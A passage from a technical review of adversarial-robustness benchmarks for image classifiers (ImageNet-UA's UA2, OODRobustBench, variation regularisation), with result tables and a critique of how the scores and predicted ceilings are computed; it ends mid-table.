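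The choice of network mattered more than the choice of norm. After adversarial training with the same L∞ budget of 4/255, a ResNet-50 had a UA2 of 7.9, a ConvNeXt-base 22.3 and a ViT-base 25.8. Some classifiers did well without any adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large had 0.0% accuracy under an L∞ attack of 4/255 but a UA2 of 19.2, so a classifier can score fairly high without resisting small Lp changes. ConvNeXt-V2 added self-supervised pretraining and a new normalisation layer to the first ConvNeXt, and UA2 rose from 10.6 to 19.1 at 198 million parameters.

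DINOv2 has the highest UA2, although its accuracy under L∞ attacks was an artefact of a weak attack. Its lead over the L∞-trained ViT-base depends on the Kaleidoscope attack, where it scores 46.2% and the ViT 8.1%. Over the other seven attacks, the ViT averages 28.3% and DINOv2 25.1%.

### Training methods that raised the score

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested several methods that go beyond ordinary Lp training. PixMix augments the training data by mixing pictures with fractals and similar patterns. Meta Noise Generation trains a network to produce the noise used in training, to help the classifier resist attacks bounded in several Lp norms. Variation regularisation penalises a classifier when its outputs differ widely among altered versions of the same picture. Kaufmann and colleagues combined it with the perceptual adversarial training (PAT) of Laidlaw and colleagues.

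| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ (4/255) | 89.3 | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ (4/255) with PixMix | 91.4 | 45.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ (8/255) | 84.3 | 41.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ (8/255) with PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ (8/255), separate comparison | 86.5 | 39.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Meta Noise Generation | 88.9 | 51.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | L2 (4,800/255) | 71.6 | 25.0 |
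| ImageNet-100 | PAT | 75.0 | 26.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | PAT with variation regularisation | 69.4 | 29.5 |

PixMix improved accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images, which is unusual for a defence. On its own, and with a smaller network, it reached a UA2 of only 15.0, so most of the combined score depends on the adversarial training. PixMix's patterns may also resemble those that the Wood, Gabor and Kaleidoscope attacks add to images. If so, part of the gain comes from training on patterns similar to those in the test.

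The paper's main text reports an increase from 21.4 to 51.1 with Meta Noise Generation. The 21.4 baseline is an L2-trained network that was 95.5% accurate on unaltered pictures, only slightly below an ordinary network's 95.8%. The L∞-trained network in the same comparison scored 39.8, so the gain over the better baseline is 11.3 points.

PAT's advantage is also smaller than it first appears. The main text compares its UA2 of 26.2 with 22.6 for the best Lp baseline, but the appendix lists an L2-trained network with 25.0. PAT therefore leads by 1.2 points of UA2 and by 3.4 points of accuracy on unaltered pictures. Adding variation regularisation raised UA2 by another 3.3 points but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 5.6.

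### The same attacks without optimisation

If the attacker leaves the settings at random values, the same functions produce random damage, similar to the snow, fog and compression faults in ImageNet-C. Kaufmann and colleagues compared the two versions on six ResNet-50 networks. In the table, mCE is the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C (lower is better).

| Training | UA2 with random settings | mCE | UA2 with optimised settings |
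|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2 | 76.7 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 59.1 | 65.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 60.2 | 61.1 | 3.0 |
| Mixup | 59.9 | 69.2 | 4.8 |
| L2 (5) | 43.2 | 89.0 | 13.9 |
| L∞ (8/255) | 40.6 | 85.1 | 10.0 |

The two adversarially trained networks rank last with random settings and first with optimised ones. The scores with random settings follow the ImageNet-C results, so those two tests measure much the same thing. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that average-case and worst-case robustness behave differently, and a good ImageNet-C result cannot replace a UA2 measurement.

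Part of the reversal occurs simply because adversarial training lowered the networks' accuracy on all pictures, including unaltered ones. The adversarially trained networks label only about 55% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary network. With random settings, the L2-trained network keeps 77% of its accuracy on unaltered pictures, the L∞-trained one 74% and the ordinary one 73%, so adversarial training did not make the networks more sensitive to random patterns.

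Individual attacks differ greatly in how much they rely on optimisation. In a test on 1,000 images, random versions of JPEG, Pixel and Snow left a ResNet-50 at 74 to 75% accuracy, about the same as on unaltered images. Random Wood lowered its accuracy to 55.7%, and random Kaleidoscope lowered it to 6.3%, leaving little room for optimisation to lower it further. An L∞-trained Swin transformer scored only 10.2% against random Kaleidoscope. Kaleidoscope is therefore closer to an average-case test than to a worst-case one for these two networks, but it is an adversarial attack for a small ConvNeXt-V2, whose accuracy was 60.7% with the random version and 3.5% with the optimised one.

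An attacker who cannot see inside the classifier can optimise the settings against another network and hope that the resulting picture also fools the target. The ResNet-50's accuracy on such pictures averaged between 37 and 43% over the eight attacks, depending on the network used to make them, compared with 56% under random settings. UA2 assumes full access to the classifier, so it overstates the danger from attackers who lack it.

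### The core attacks in a 2025 study

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies a defender who first trains a classifier on one attack and later fine-tunes it as new attacks appear. It uses all eight core attacks at the medium budget, plus L2, L∞, StAdv and ReColorAdv.

The 2023 paper's results for classifiers trained on a single attack bear on the recommendation of L2 training. On CIFAR-10, averaging its figures for the eight core attacks gives an accuracy of 49.6% after L2 training with a budget of 0.5 and 51.4% after L∞ training with a budget of 8/255. L2 training again did better against JPEG, by 64.2% to 54.0%. The L2 budget was half the one Kaufmann and colleagues had used on CIFAR-10, and the L2-trained classifier kept more of its ordinary accuracy, so the two studies do not flatly contradict each other.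 Together they suggest that neither norm is reliably better against these attacks.

The L∞ figure of 51.4% is also about ten points above what Kaufmann and colleagues reported for the same type of network, training budget and attack level. Differences in training or attack settings may explain the gap, but it makes UA2 scores from different papers risky to compare.

Dai and colleagues then added penalties on how far an alteration can move the classifier's raw outputs. Variation regularisation raised the average over the eight core attacks from 49.6% to 52.5% after L2 training, but by only half a point after L∞ training. A penalty based on uniform random noise, which takes less compute, raised the L∞-trained classifier's average over all twelve attacks from 48.7% to 51.6%, but lowered its core-attack average from 51.4% to 50.8%. The whole gain came from the other four attacks, mainly StAdv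 and ReColorAdv.

The fine-tuning experiments also used the core attacks for training. Dai and colleagues tested 144 pairs of a first attack and a later one on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For a classifier trained on L2 and then fine-tuned on Snow, penalising the distance between its outputs for original and attacked images raised union accuracy over the two attacks by 7.85 points. Such a classifier has already trained on Snow, so scoring it fairly on UA2 would require replacing Snow with another attack.

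## OODRobustBench (2023): six attacks in two families

OODRobustBench also dates from 2023, but it uses none of the ImageNet-UA attacks. Li and colleagues wanted to compare hundreds of classifiers, so they chose six established attacks and grouped them by whether an Lp norm limits the change to the image. The term "threat shift" comes from this benchmark. "OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning that test conditions differ from those in training.

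Half of the benchmark covers threat shift, and the other half consists of 23 dataset shifts, which keep the training attack but change the pictures. Eight are alternative test sets, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The other 15 are random corruptions, each at five levels of severity. Some, such as fog, snow and elastic distortion, have the same names as attacks in other suites, but in OODRobustBench the fog is random, and the attacker adds small Lp changes to the foggy picture.

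### The attacks and their settings

Two of the attacks are norm-bounded. One keeps the norm used in training but raises the budget, and the other switches between L∞ and L2. The remaining four are not norm-bounded. PPGD and LPA limit the LPIPS distance, StAdv moves pixels, and ReColorAdv changes colours.

The settings depend on how the classifier was trained. Most classifiers in the benchmark belong to one of three set-ups.

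| | CIFAR-10, L∞ | CIFAR-10, L2 | ImageNet, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training budget | L∞ 8/255 | L2 0.5 | L∞ 4/255 |
| Same norm, larger budget | L∞ 12/255 | L2 1 | L∞ 8/255 |
| Different norm | L2 0.5 | L∞ 8/255 | L2 1 |
| PPGD | 0.5, 40 steps | 0.5, 40 steps | 0.5, 40 steps |
| LPA | 0.5, 40 steps | 0.5, 40 steps | 0.5, 40 steps |
| StAdv | 0.05, 100 steps | 0.05, 100 steps | 0.05, 200 steps |
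| ReColorAdv | 0.06, 100 steps | 0.06, 100 steps | 0.06, 200 steps |

The norm-bounded tests differ in difficulty across the three set-ups. The larger budget is 1.5 times the training budget for L∞ classifiers on CIFAR-10 and twice the training budget for the other two set-ups.

The tests with a different norm vary more. An L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by about 2.3 levels out of 255, while L∞ training allowed 8. On ImageNet, an L2 budget of 1 is about 0.7 of a level per value, compared with 4 in training. An attacker can still exceed the training limit on some values by concentrating the change on fewer of them. The L2-trained classifiers face a much larger increase, since the L2 size of a full L∞ change of 8/255 is more than three times their training budget. Threat-shift scores from different set-ups are therefore not comparable.

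Li and colleagues call PPGD and LPA imperceptible, and ReColorAdv and StAdv perceptible. But in a Mechanical Turk study by Laidlaw and colleagues, workers noticed LPA more often than StAdv at these budgets. The actual difference between the two pairs is that only PPGD and LPA limit a distance meant to approximate human perception.

### Reasons for choosing these six

Li and colleagues say they chose these attacks partly because they cover a wide range of threat shifts. The suite includes changes to pixel values, geometry and colour. But PPGD and LPA both search the images within an LPIPS distance of 0.5 from the original, so the six attacks represent only five threat models. MultiRobustBench treats the pair as one attack.

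LPA is also usually stronger than PPGD. In Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, only one of twelve classifiers had lower accuracy under PPGD than under LPA, and the difference was 0.4 points. PPGD therefore adds little information about which images are vulnerable.

The suite has no L1 attack, no JPEG attack and nothing like Fog, Snow or Wood. Kang and colleagues recommended four attacks as a starting set in 2019 (L1, L2-JPEG, Elastic and Fog). Only Elastic has a closely similar attack in this suite, StAdv.

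Li and colleagues also chose these attacks as representative of their categories, noting that each has more than 100 citations. Widely used attacks make results easier to compare with earlier work, and other researchers have had time to find faults in them. However, a citation count measures popularity and favours older attacks. It is weak evidence that StAdv behaves like other spatial attacks. PPGD and LPA come from the same paper, so their citations aren't independent evidence.

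Popular attacks are also less suitable for testing defences against unforeseen attacks, because researchers are likely to try a defence on the best-known attacks and adjust it based on the results, even if they never train on those attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted their training budgets this way.

Li and colleagues say they took their attack settings from two earlier studies that had tested them well. One was by Laidlaw and colleagues. The other, *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* by Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), introduced variation regularisation. The settings for the four non-norm-bounded attacks largely match these sources. For example, the 100 steps for StAdv and ReColorAdv on CIFAR-10 are the same as in Laidlaw and colleagues' published code.

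The norm-bounded settings match less well:

- On CIFAR-10, both earlier studies used an L2 budget of 1 in their main tests. OODRobustBench uses half that for L∞-trained classifiers.
- On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues used an L2 budget of 1,200/255, or about 4.7. OODRobustBench uses 1 on ImageNet.

Dai and colleagues tested the ImageNet L2 budget of 1 on ImageNette in a 2022 study. Their results suggest that it is too small to be a useful test of L∞-trained models. A ResNet-18 trained on L∞ changes of 8/255 had 49.63% accuracy against changes of that size. When the attacker could also use L2 changes of up to 1, accuracy stayed at 49.63%, so the L2 attack fooled no additional pictures. On CIFAR-10, where the pictures are much smaller, adding an L2 attack with the same budget lowered the accuracy of an L∞-trained ResNet-18 from 47.47% to 24.94%.

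OODRobustBench's ImageNet classifiers were trained on smaller L∞ changes (4/255), so an L2 attack with a budget of 1 might fool them on a few more images. This is probably still a mild test.

Li and colleagues left out the ImageNet-UA attacks because of limited computing resources. Each classifier already required 86 adversarial evaluations: one with the training attack on the original test set, 79 under dataset shift and six under threat shift. The total for 706 classifiers was 60,716 evaluations. The eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA would have added 5,648, or about 9%.

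The compute needed for one evaluation varies widely, so the number of evaluations is only a rough guide to the total. Some of the chosen attacks need a lot of compute. LPA repeats its 40 steps in five rounds, and when AlexNet measures the distance, each step takes three forward and two backward passes through a network. The total is about 600 forward and 400 backward passes per picture. Most ImageNet-UA attacks need little more compute than ordinary PGD, so replacing PPGD or LPA with one or two of them would probably have broadened the suite with little or no extra compute.

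### MM5 in place of AutoAttack

AutoAttack is too slow to run 80 times on every classifier, so Li and colleagues used MM5, an attack that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022. MM5 is about 32 times faster, so 80 runs of it take about as long as two or three runs of AutoAttack.

MM stands for "minimum margin". The margin is the correct label's raw output minus a wrong label's. The attack searches within the budget for the image with the smallest margin, and it succeeds once the margin falls below zero. To save time, it ranks the wrong labels and focuses on the most promising ones.

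Li and colleagues compared MM5 with AutoAttack on the public RobustBench classifiers in all three set-ups. The mean gap in robust accuracy was 0.16 points, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Two classifiers had gaps well above the usual half a point, so the researchers evaluated them with MM+, a more thorough version whose results were close to AutoAttack's.

They also tested ten L∞-trained classifiers with several attacks. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for four of them on the original test sets.

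| Classifier | PGD, 100 steps | MM5 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wong2020Fast | 46.6 | 43.3 | 43.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Wang2020Improving | 62.6 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| ImageNet, Engstrom2019Robustness | 32.9 | 29.8 | 29.2 |
| ImageNet, Singh2023Revisiting ViT-S | 51.4 | 48.5 | 48.1 |

Across all ten classifiers, MM5's results were 0.1 to 0.6 points above AutoAttack's, while PGD's were 3.0 to 6.3 points above. On randomly corrupted images, MM5 differed from AutoAttack by at most 0.4 points. MM5 is therefore a good substitute for AutoAttack when a classifier is attacked under the threat model it was trained against.

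However, the comparison used the training norms and budgets, while the threat-shift tests use larger budgets and different norms. MM5 may well remain accurate in those tests, but the small gap doesn't establish that. The gap also isn't evidence about PPGD, LPA, StAdv or ReColorAdv, which are separate attacks with their own weaknesses.

### Which classifiers qualified

Li and colleagues adopted the entry rules that Croce and colleagues had set for RobustBench. A classifier must meet three conditions:

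1. Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero, so gradient-based attacks can work on it.
2. It gives the same output every time it sees the same picture. With a random component, a gradient computed on one run may mislead the attacker on the next.
3. It does not solve an optimisation problem before answering. Such a loop is difficult for an attacker to compute gradients through.

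Most adversarially trained classifiers qualify for the benchmark, but its rules exclude most defences that clean up a picture before classifying it, since these usually rely on randomness or an optimisation loop. Standard attacks often fail against such defences even though an attack adapted to the defence may succeed. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how to test these defences and said they would include them if one emerged. The exclusion makes the scores more trustworthy, but the benchmark provides little evidence on whether these defences work against unforeseen attacks.

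The 706 classifiers divide as follows:

| Training | Classifiers |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 396 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 239 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 56 |
| CIFAR-10, for robustness to non-norm-bounded attacks | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, for robustness to random corruptions | 5 |

Only 187 of the 706 models came from RobustBench or other published work. Li and colleagues trained the other 519 themselves on CIFAR-10, using 20 network architectures but only four training methods, all variants of PGD training or TRADES, so the collection varies more in architecture than in training method.

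Some of the classifiers the researchers trained themselves performed poorly. Before looking for general trends, the researchers removed every classifier whose accuracy on unaltered pictures and robust accuracy under the training attack added up to less than 110. A classifier with 75% and 30%, for example, would be removed. This left 557 classifiers. The filter doesn't measure performance against unforeseen attacks, so it could remove a classifier that resists them well but is weak against the training attack.

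### From six accuracies to one score

The threat-shift score is the plain mean of the six robust accuracies:

threat-shift score = (1/6) × [Acc(same norm) + Acc(different norm) + Acc(PPGD) + Acc(LPA) + Acc(StAdv) + Acc(ReColorAdv)]

For dataset shift, Li and colleagues average robust accuracy over the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, and separately over the four alternative test sets. The dataset-shift score is the mean of these two averages. The overall score is then

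overall score = (threat-shift score + dataset-shift score) / 2

For example, a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 averaged 45.5% over the two norm-bounded attacks and 19.1% over the other four. Its threat-shift score was (2 × 45.5 + 4 × 19.1) / 6 = 27.9. With a dataset-shift score of 30.2, its overall score was about 29.1.

The non-norm-bounded family makes up two-thirds of the threat-shift score because it has four of the six attacks. PPGD and LPA account for one-third of the score, although they share a threat model. In the overall score, each attack has a weight of one-twelfth, five times the one-sixtieth given to a corruption such as fog.

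Dai and colleagues scored unforeseen attacks differently in 2022. They called an attacker unforeseen only if it could produce every image in the training threat model, plus others. Raising the budget under the same norm satisfies this definition, but switching from L∞ to L2 or StAdv does not. They therefore combined each new attack with the training attack and reported union accuracy over the two.

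Under that rule, a classifier's score can't exceed its accuracy under the training attack, but OODRobustBench scores each attack separately, so the score under a new attack can be higher. The L∞-trained CIFAR-10 classifier of Laidlaw and colleagues had 49.0% accuracy under L∞ and 54.5% under ReColorAdv. OODRobustBench would include 54.5% in its mean, whereas accuracy under the union of the two attacks could be at most 49.0%. Separate scores show more clearly how much damage each attack does, but they assume that an attacker who uses a new attack stops using the training attack.

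The six attacks also stay the same for every classifier within a set-up, even one trained on some of them. For instance, Li and colleagues tested some classifiers trained jointly on L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv, and others trained on LPIPS-bounded attacks. They acknowledge that part of these classifiers' advantage comes from having trained on some of the test attacks, which makes it hard to compare different types of defence fairly.

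## OODRobustBench results: which robustness carries over

Under threat shift, the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers lost an average of 18 percentage points of robust accuracy, the L2-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers lost 42, and the L∞-trained ImageNet classifiers lost 22. Li and colleagues measured these losses as robust accuracy under the training attack (seen robustness) minus the mean over the six unforeseen attacks. Part of the 42-point loss arose because the L2-trained classifiers were tested with a much larger increase in attack budget. Under dataset shift, the same three groups lost 18, 20 and 27 points.

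Classifiers that were more robust to the training attack also lost more robustness under threat shift. The best L∞-trained CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 70.8% to 35.8%, and one of the weakest published ones fell from 43.3% to 24.8%. The gap between them shrank from 27.5 points to 11.

### Fitting a line through the classifiers

To see whether seen robustness predicts unforeseen robustness, Li and colleagues plotted each classifier as a point and fitted a straight line:

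y = slope × x + intercept

Here x is seen robustness and y is robust accuracy under one unforeseen attack or averaged over several. The slope is how many percentage points y rises, on average, for each percentage point increase in x. R² is the share of the variance in y across classifiers that the line explains. It is 1 if every classifier lies on the line and 0 if the line predicts y no better than its mean does.

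The approach comes from research on ordinary accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reported linear trends under several natural changes in the images, but noted that L∞ robustness does not follow a linear trend. Ordinary classifiers have almost no L∞ robustness, while several defences have a fair amount. Li and colleagues put robust accuracy on both axes and fitted their lines to adversarially trained classifiers. The lines therefore don't describe networks such as ConvNeXt-V2-large, which had 0% accuracy under an L∞ attack but did fairly well on ImageNet-UA.

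For the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, the lines for the two families of attacks were quite different. The last column of the table shows each line's value for a classifier with 50% seen robustness.

| Test attack | Slope | Intercept | R² | Prediction at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 12/255 | 0.96 | −17.26 | 0.98 | 30.7% |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.36 | 43.48 | 0.74 | 61.5% |
| **Mean of the norm-bounded attacks** | 0.66 | 13.11 | 0.98 | 46.1% |
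| ReColorAdv | 1.1 | 7.37 | 0.83 | 62.4% |
| PPGD | 0.21 | −3.38 | 0.29 | 7.1% |
| StAdv | 0.13 | −0.70 | 0.10 | 5.8% |
| LPA | 0.026 | −0.61 | 0.02 | 0.7% |
| **Mean of the non-norm-bounded attacks** | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 19.2% |

Ten extra points of seen robustness come with 6.6 extra points against the norm-bounded attacks and 3.7 against the others. The second figure depends heavily on ReColorAdv. When the same classifiers face several attacks, the least-squares line for their mean robustness is the average of the lines for each attack, and ReColorAdv contributes about three-quarters of the slope for the second group. Without it, the average slope for PPGD, StAdv and LPA is 0.12, so ten extra points of seen robustness come with about 1.2 points against those three attacks.

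The loss also varies widely around the average, depending on the attack. At 50% seen robustness, predicted accuracy is about 12 points higher under the L2 attack and ReColorAdv than under the training attack, but 43 to 49 points lower under PPGD, StAdv and LPA.

The R² for LPA is near zero partly because almost every L∞-trained classifier fails almost completely under LPA at this budget. This leaves few differences to predict, and a few unusual classifiers can dominate the fit. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the classifiers, is 0.55 for LPA and 0.44 for StAdv. More robust classifiers therefore tend to rank higher under both attacks, but their accuracies are usually too low to be useful in practice.

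### How the choice of classifiers changes the fit

The lines also depend on which classifiers are included. To test how much, Li and colleagues removed the weaker classifiers in stages, and also fitted only the published ones, leaving out those they had trained themselves. The table gives R² for each attack.

| Test attack | CIFAR-10 L∞ | CIFAR-10 L∞, published only | CIFAR-10 L2 | CIFAR-10 L2, published only | ImageNet L∞ |
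|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same norm, larger budget | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Different norm | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| ReColorAdv | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| PPGD | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| StAdv | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| LPA | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

Among the published L∞-trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, seen robustness remains a good predictor only of robustness to L∞ attacks with a larger budget. Its R² for the L2 attack falls to 0.46, slightly below that for ReColorAdv. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker fits to the published classifiers' more varied training. Removing weak classifiers also narrows the range of seen robustness, which tends to lower R² even if the underlying relationship stays the same.

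For L2-trained classifiers, most of the correlations became stronger. The published classifiers and the researchers' own follow different lines, most visibly under PPGD, so a single line fits the combined set poorly, and removing either group improves the fit. Among published L2-trained classifiers, seen robustness accounts for 61 to 82% of the differences in robustness under the four non-norm-bounded attacks. The weak link between the two families was therefore found mainly for L∞ training on CIFAR-10.

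Robustness under dataset shift was usually a slightly better predictor than robustness on the original pictures. In Li and colleagues' figures for the non-norm-bounded attacks, it was better in nine of twelve comparisons, tied in one and worse in two, both on ImageNet, although they write that it was better in every set-up. Most of the improvements were small. For PPGD and L∞-trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, for example, R² rose from 0.29 to 0.32.

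### The predicted ceilings

Li and colleagues then extended each line to a hypothetical classifier with perfect seen robustness:

ceiling = slope × 100 + intercept

The ceiling on the mean over the six attacks is 52% for L∞ training on CIFAR-10, 35% for L2 training on CIFAR-10 and 52% for L∞ training on ImageNet. Li and colleagues conclude that using existing methods to improve robustness to seen attacks is unlikely to produce classifiers that withstand unforeseen ones.

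This conclusion assumes that the linear trend continues well beyond the data. The highest seen robustness in their published rankings is 70.8%, 85.0% and 59.8% in the three set-ups. On ImageNet, the line therefore extends 40 points past the best classifier. Applying the formula to each attack's published line gives these approximate ceilings, in per cent:

| Test attack | CIFAR-10 L∞ | CIFAR-10 L2 | ImageNet L∞ |
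|---|---|---|---|
| Same norm, larger budget | 79 | 66 | 62 |
| Different norm | 79 | 55 | 118 |
| ReColorAdv | 117 | 71 | 98 |
| PPGD | 18 | 17 | 33 |
| StAdv | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| LPA | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Two of the values exceed 100%, so those trends must flatten before seen robustness reaches 100%. Li and colleagues cap such values at 100% when reporting ceilings for single attacks. Capping them before averaging would lower the two overall ceilings of 52% by about three points, which hardly affects the argument.

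The low ceilings for LPA and StAdv don't establish that a classifier with perfect seen robustness would fail under these attacks, because they mostly reflect the failures of today's classifiers. The line for LPA has an R² of only 0.02, so it is almost useless for predicting how a much more robust classifier would do.

### Effective robustness: doing better than the line

A new method can break the trend by producing classifiers that lie above the line. Li and colleagues measure this with effective robustness, a score adapted from earlier work on ordinary accuracy:

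effective robustness = actual unforeseen robustness − unforeseen robustness predicted from seen robustness

For example, one classifier trained with hypersphere embedding (HE) had 53.8% seen robustness. The line predicts a threat-shift score of 30.0%, but its actual score was 46.2%, so its effective robustness is 16.2 points. A classifier can have high effective robustness and still have low unforeseen robustness if its predicted score is very low.

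Li and colleagues compared published classifiers that differed mainly in one respect. The table shows a selection of these comparisons, and each entry gives the values before and after the change. WRN stands for WideResNet, a family of convolutional networks, and ViT stands for vision transformer.

| Change | Seen robustness | Threat-shift score | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra real pictures, WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 57.2 → 66.0 | 29.4 → 34.0 | −2.2 → −1.7 |
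| Random crops → TrivialAugment, ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 47.0 → 46.6 | 27.4 → 30.4 | 0.6 → 3.8 |
| Random crops → TrivialAugment, WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 52.4 → 54.2 | 26.5 → 28.6 | −2.8 → −1.5 |
| ResNet-152 → ViT-B, ImageNet | 43.6 → 45.9 | 17.2 → 23.0 | −3.5 → 1.0 |
| WRN-28-10 → WRN-106-16, CIFAR-10 | 60.9 → 64.8 | 33.6 → 33.9 | 0.4 → −1.2 |
| ResNet-50 → ResNet-152, ImageNet | 32.0 → 43.6 | 13.7 → 17.2 | −0.5 → −3.5 |

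Extra training pictures raised the threat-shift score by 4.6 points, but the line predicts almost all of this gain from the higher seen robustness. Synthetic pictures raised the score by 4.3 points and effective robustness by less than 0.1. Li and colleagues count extra data among the methods that improve effective robustness, but differences this small between single classifiers are weak evidence of this.

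TrivialAugment, an augmentation method that applies a randomly chosen alteration to each training image, helped more, raising effective robustness by 3.2 points on the vision transformer and 1.3 points on the WideResNet. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, did about as well.

On ImageNet, the vision transformer had only slightly more seen robustness than ResNet-152 but scored almost six points higher under threat shift. Two other modern networks, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B, scored highest under threat shift in this comparison, at 27.0%. Much of that came from their high seen robustness, and their effective robustness was slightly negative.

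Larger networks were more robust to the attack used in training but gained little robustness to unforeseen attacks. WRN-106-16, which has more than eleven times as many parameters as WRN-28-10, scored 3.9 points higher under the training attack and 0.3 points higher under threat shift. This is consistent with MultiRobustBench, which used different attacks and scores and found that smaller networks generally did better over many attacks.

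The training method made the largest difference. The table compares four methods with ordinary PGD training, all on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) is designed to increase each image's distance from the boundary where the label changes. Adaptive smoothing (AS) combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

| Training | Unaltered | Seen robustness | Threat-shift score | Effective robustness |
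|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.5 | 52.4 | 26.5 | −2.8 |
| Variation regularisation (VR) | 72.7 | 49.9 | 34.7 | 6.6 |
| PGD | 85.3 | 53.5 | 27.9 | −1.9 |
| HE | 85.1 | 53.8 | 46.2 | 16.2 |
| PGD | 80.4 | 39.0 | 21.8 | −1.3 |
| MMA | 84.4 | 41.9 | 35.1 | 10.7 |
| PGD | 91.1 | 66.0 | 34.0 | −1.7 |
| AS | 95.2 | 69.5 | 46.7 | 9.4 |

If the scores of HE, MMA and AS reflect real robustness rather than weak attacks, classifiers could exceed the predicted ceiling of 52%. A classifier with AS's seen robustness (69.5%) and HE's surplus would score about 53.5%. Li and colleagues call these methods promising for that reason, and found that the other techniques they evaluated had little or no effective robustness.

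The same calculation would make a classifier trained on StAdv or ReColorAdv look better than it should, because the line comes from classifiers that were not trained on those attacks.

### Changes in rank

Most classifiers kept roughly the same rank when Li and colleagues switched from seen robustness to the overall score. The top two L∞-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers swapped places, which put AS first.

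HE moved from 70th to third entirely because of threat shift. Its threat-shift score was 18 points higher than that of the PGD classifier paired with it in the table, while their dataset-shift scores were close, at 32.5% for HE and 32.1% for the PGD classifier.

A WRN-28-10 trained with extra synthetic data instead fell from 22nd to 57th. Its robust accuracy dropped by 46 points under random Gaussian noise, compared with an average drop of nine. Three other published classifiers trained by the same method did not have this problem, so Li and colleagues suspect that something specific to that training run caused it.

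Large changes in rank were rarer in the other set-ups. Li and colleagues ranked 19 L2-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers individually, and none moved by more than three places. On ImageNet, a vision transformer made the biggest gain in the published ranking, rising from 14th to eighth.

### Variation regularisation and its bound

VR is the only one of the four training methods designed for unforeseen attacks. Dai and colleagues derived it in 2022 from a bound on how much a classifier's loss can grow when the attacker moves from the threat model used in training to one that contains it.

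They split the classifier into two parts. The first, h, turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and the second, g, turns the features into outputs. The variation of h over a threat model N is

V(h, N) = average over x of [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

This measure doesn't use the correct labels. It is the average, over all pictures, of the largest distance between the features of any two altered versions of the same picture. For example, if three versions have the features (1, 0), (1, 3) and (5, 3), the distances between them are 3, 4 and 5, so the picture contributes 5 to the average.

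Write L_S and L_T for the average loss under the worst attack in S and in T. The bound is

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

where σ limits how far g can stretch a distance between features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change as the outputs change. The proof has three steps:

1. The difference between the two worst-case losses is at most the largest difference in loss between any picture in T and any picture in S.
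2. That difference is at most ρ × σ times the distance between the two pictures' features.
3. Since T contains S, both pictures belong to T, so the distance is at most the largest distance within T. Averaging over the original pictures gives V(h, T).

If ρ = 1.4, σ = 1 and V(h, T) = 0.5, the loss can rise by at most 0.7.

A defender who doesn't know T cannot compute V(h, T). Dai and colleagues therefore introduce an expansion function s, which converts variation over S into an upper limit on variation over T:

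V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))

The function must increase with its input and fall to zero as its input does. If such a function exists, reducing variation over S also lowers the limit on the loss under T, and the defender need not know T to do so. VR adds a penalty for this variation to adversarial training:

min over f of the average over (x, y) of [ max over z in S(x) of L(f(z), y) + λ × max over x₁, x₂ in S(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

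The number λ sets the penalty's strength. For Lp attacks, the trainer finds x₁ and x₂ by running PGD on two altered copies at once to push their features apart. In the main experiments, h was the whole network, so the penalty applied directly to its raw outputs.

### When the bound is informative

The bound is useful for T only if variation over S gives information about variation over T. If S contains only the original picture, V(h, S) is zero for every classifier, however much its features vary over T. In that case, no expansion function exists for an unrestricted class of networks.

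Dai and colleagues proved that an expansion function exists for linear feature extractors and Lp attacks if the extractor does not stretch some directions vastly more than others. The guarantee can still be loose. If the limits on valid pixel values are ignored, doubling the L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 exactly doubles a linear extractor's variation, but the expansion function in the proof multiplies the original variation by at least 2 × √3,072, or about 111.

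They had no such proof for neural networks, so they relied on measurements. For each source attack, they computed variation for 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 and drew the lowest straight line through zero that lay above all the points. They used the slopes to predict a limit on the loss under several targets, each of which also includes the source attack. The table compares the predicted limit with the measured loss for networks trained with and without VR.

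| Source | Target | Without VR: predicted limit | Without VR: measured | With VR: predicted limit | With VR: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
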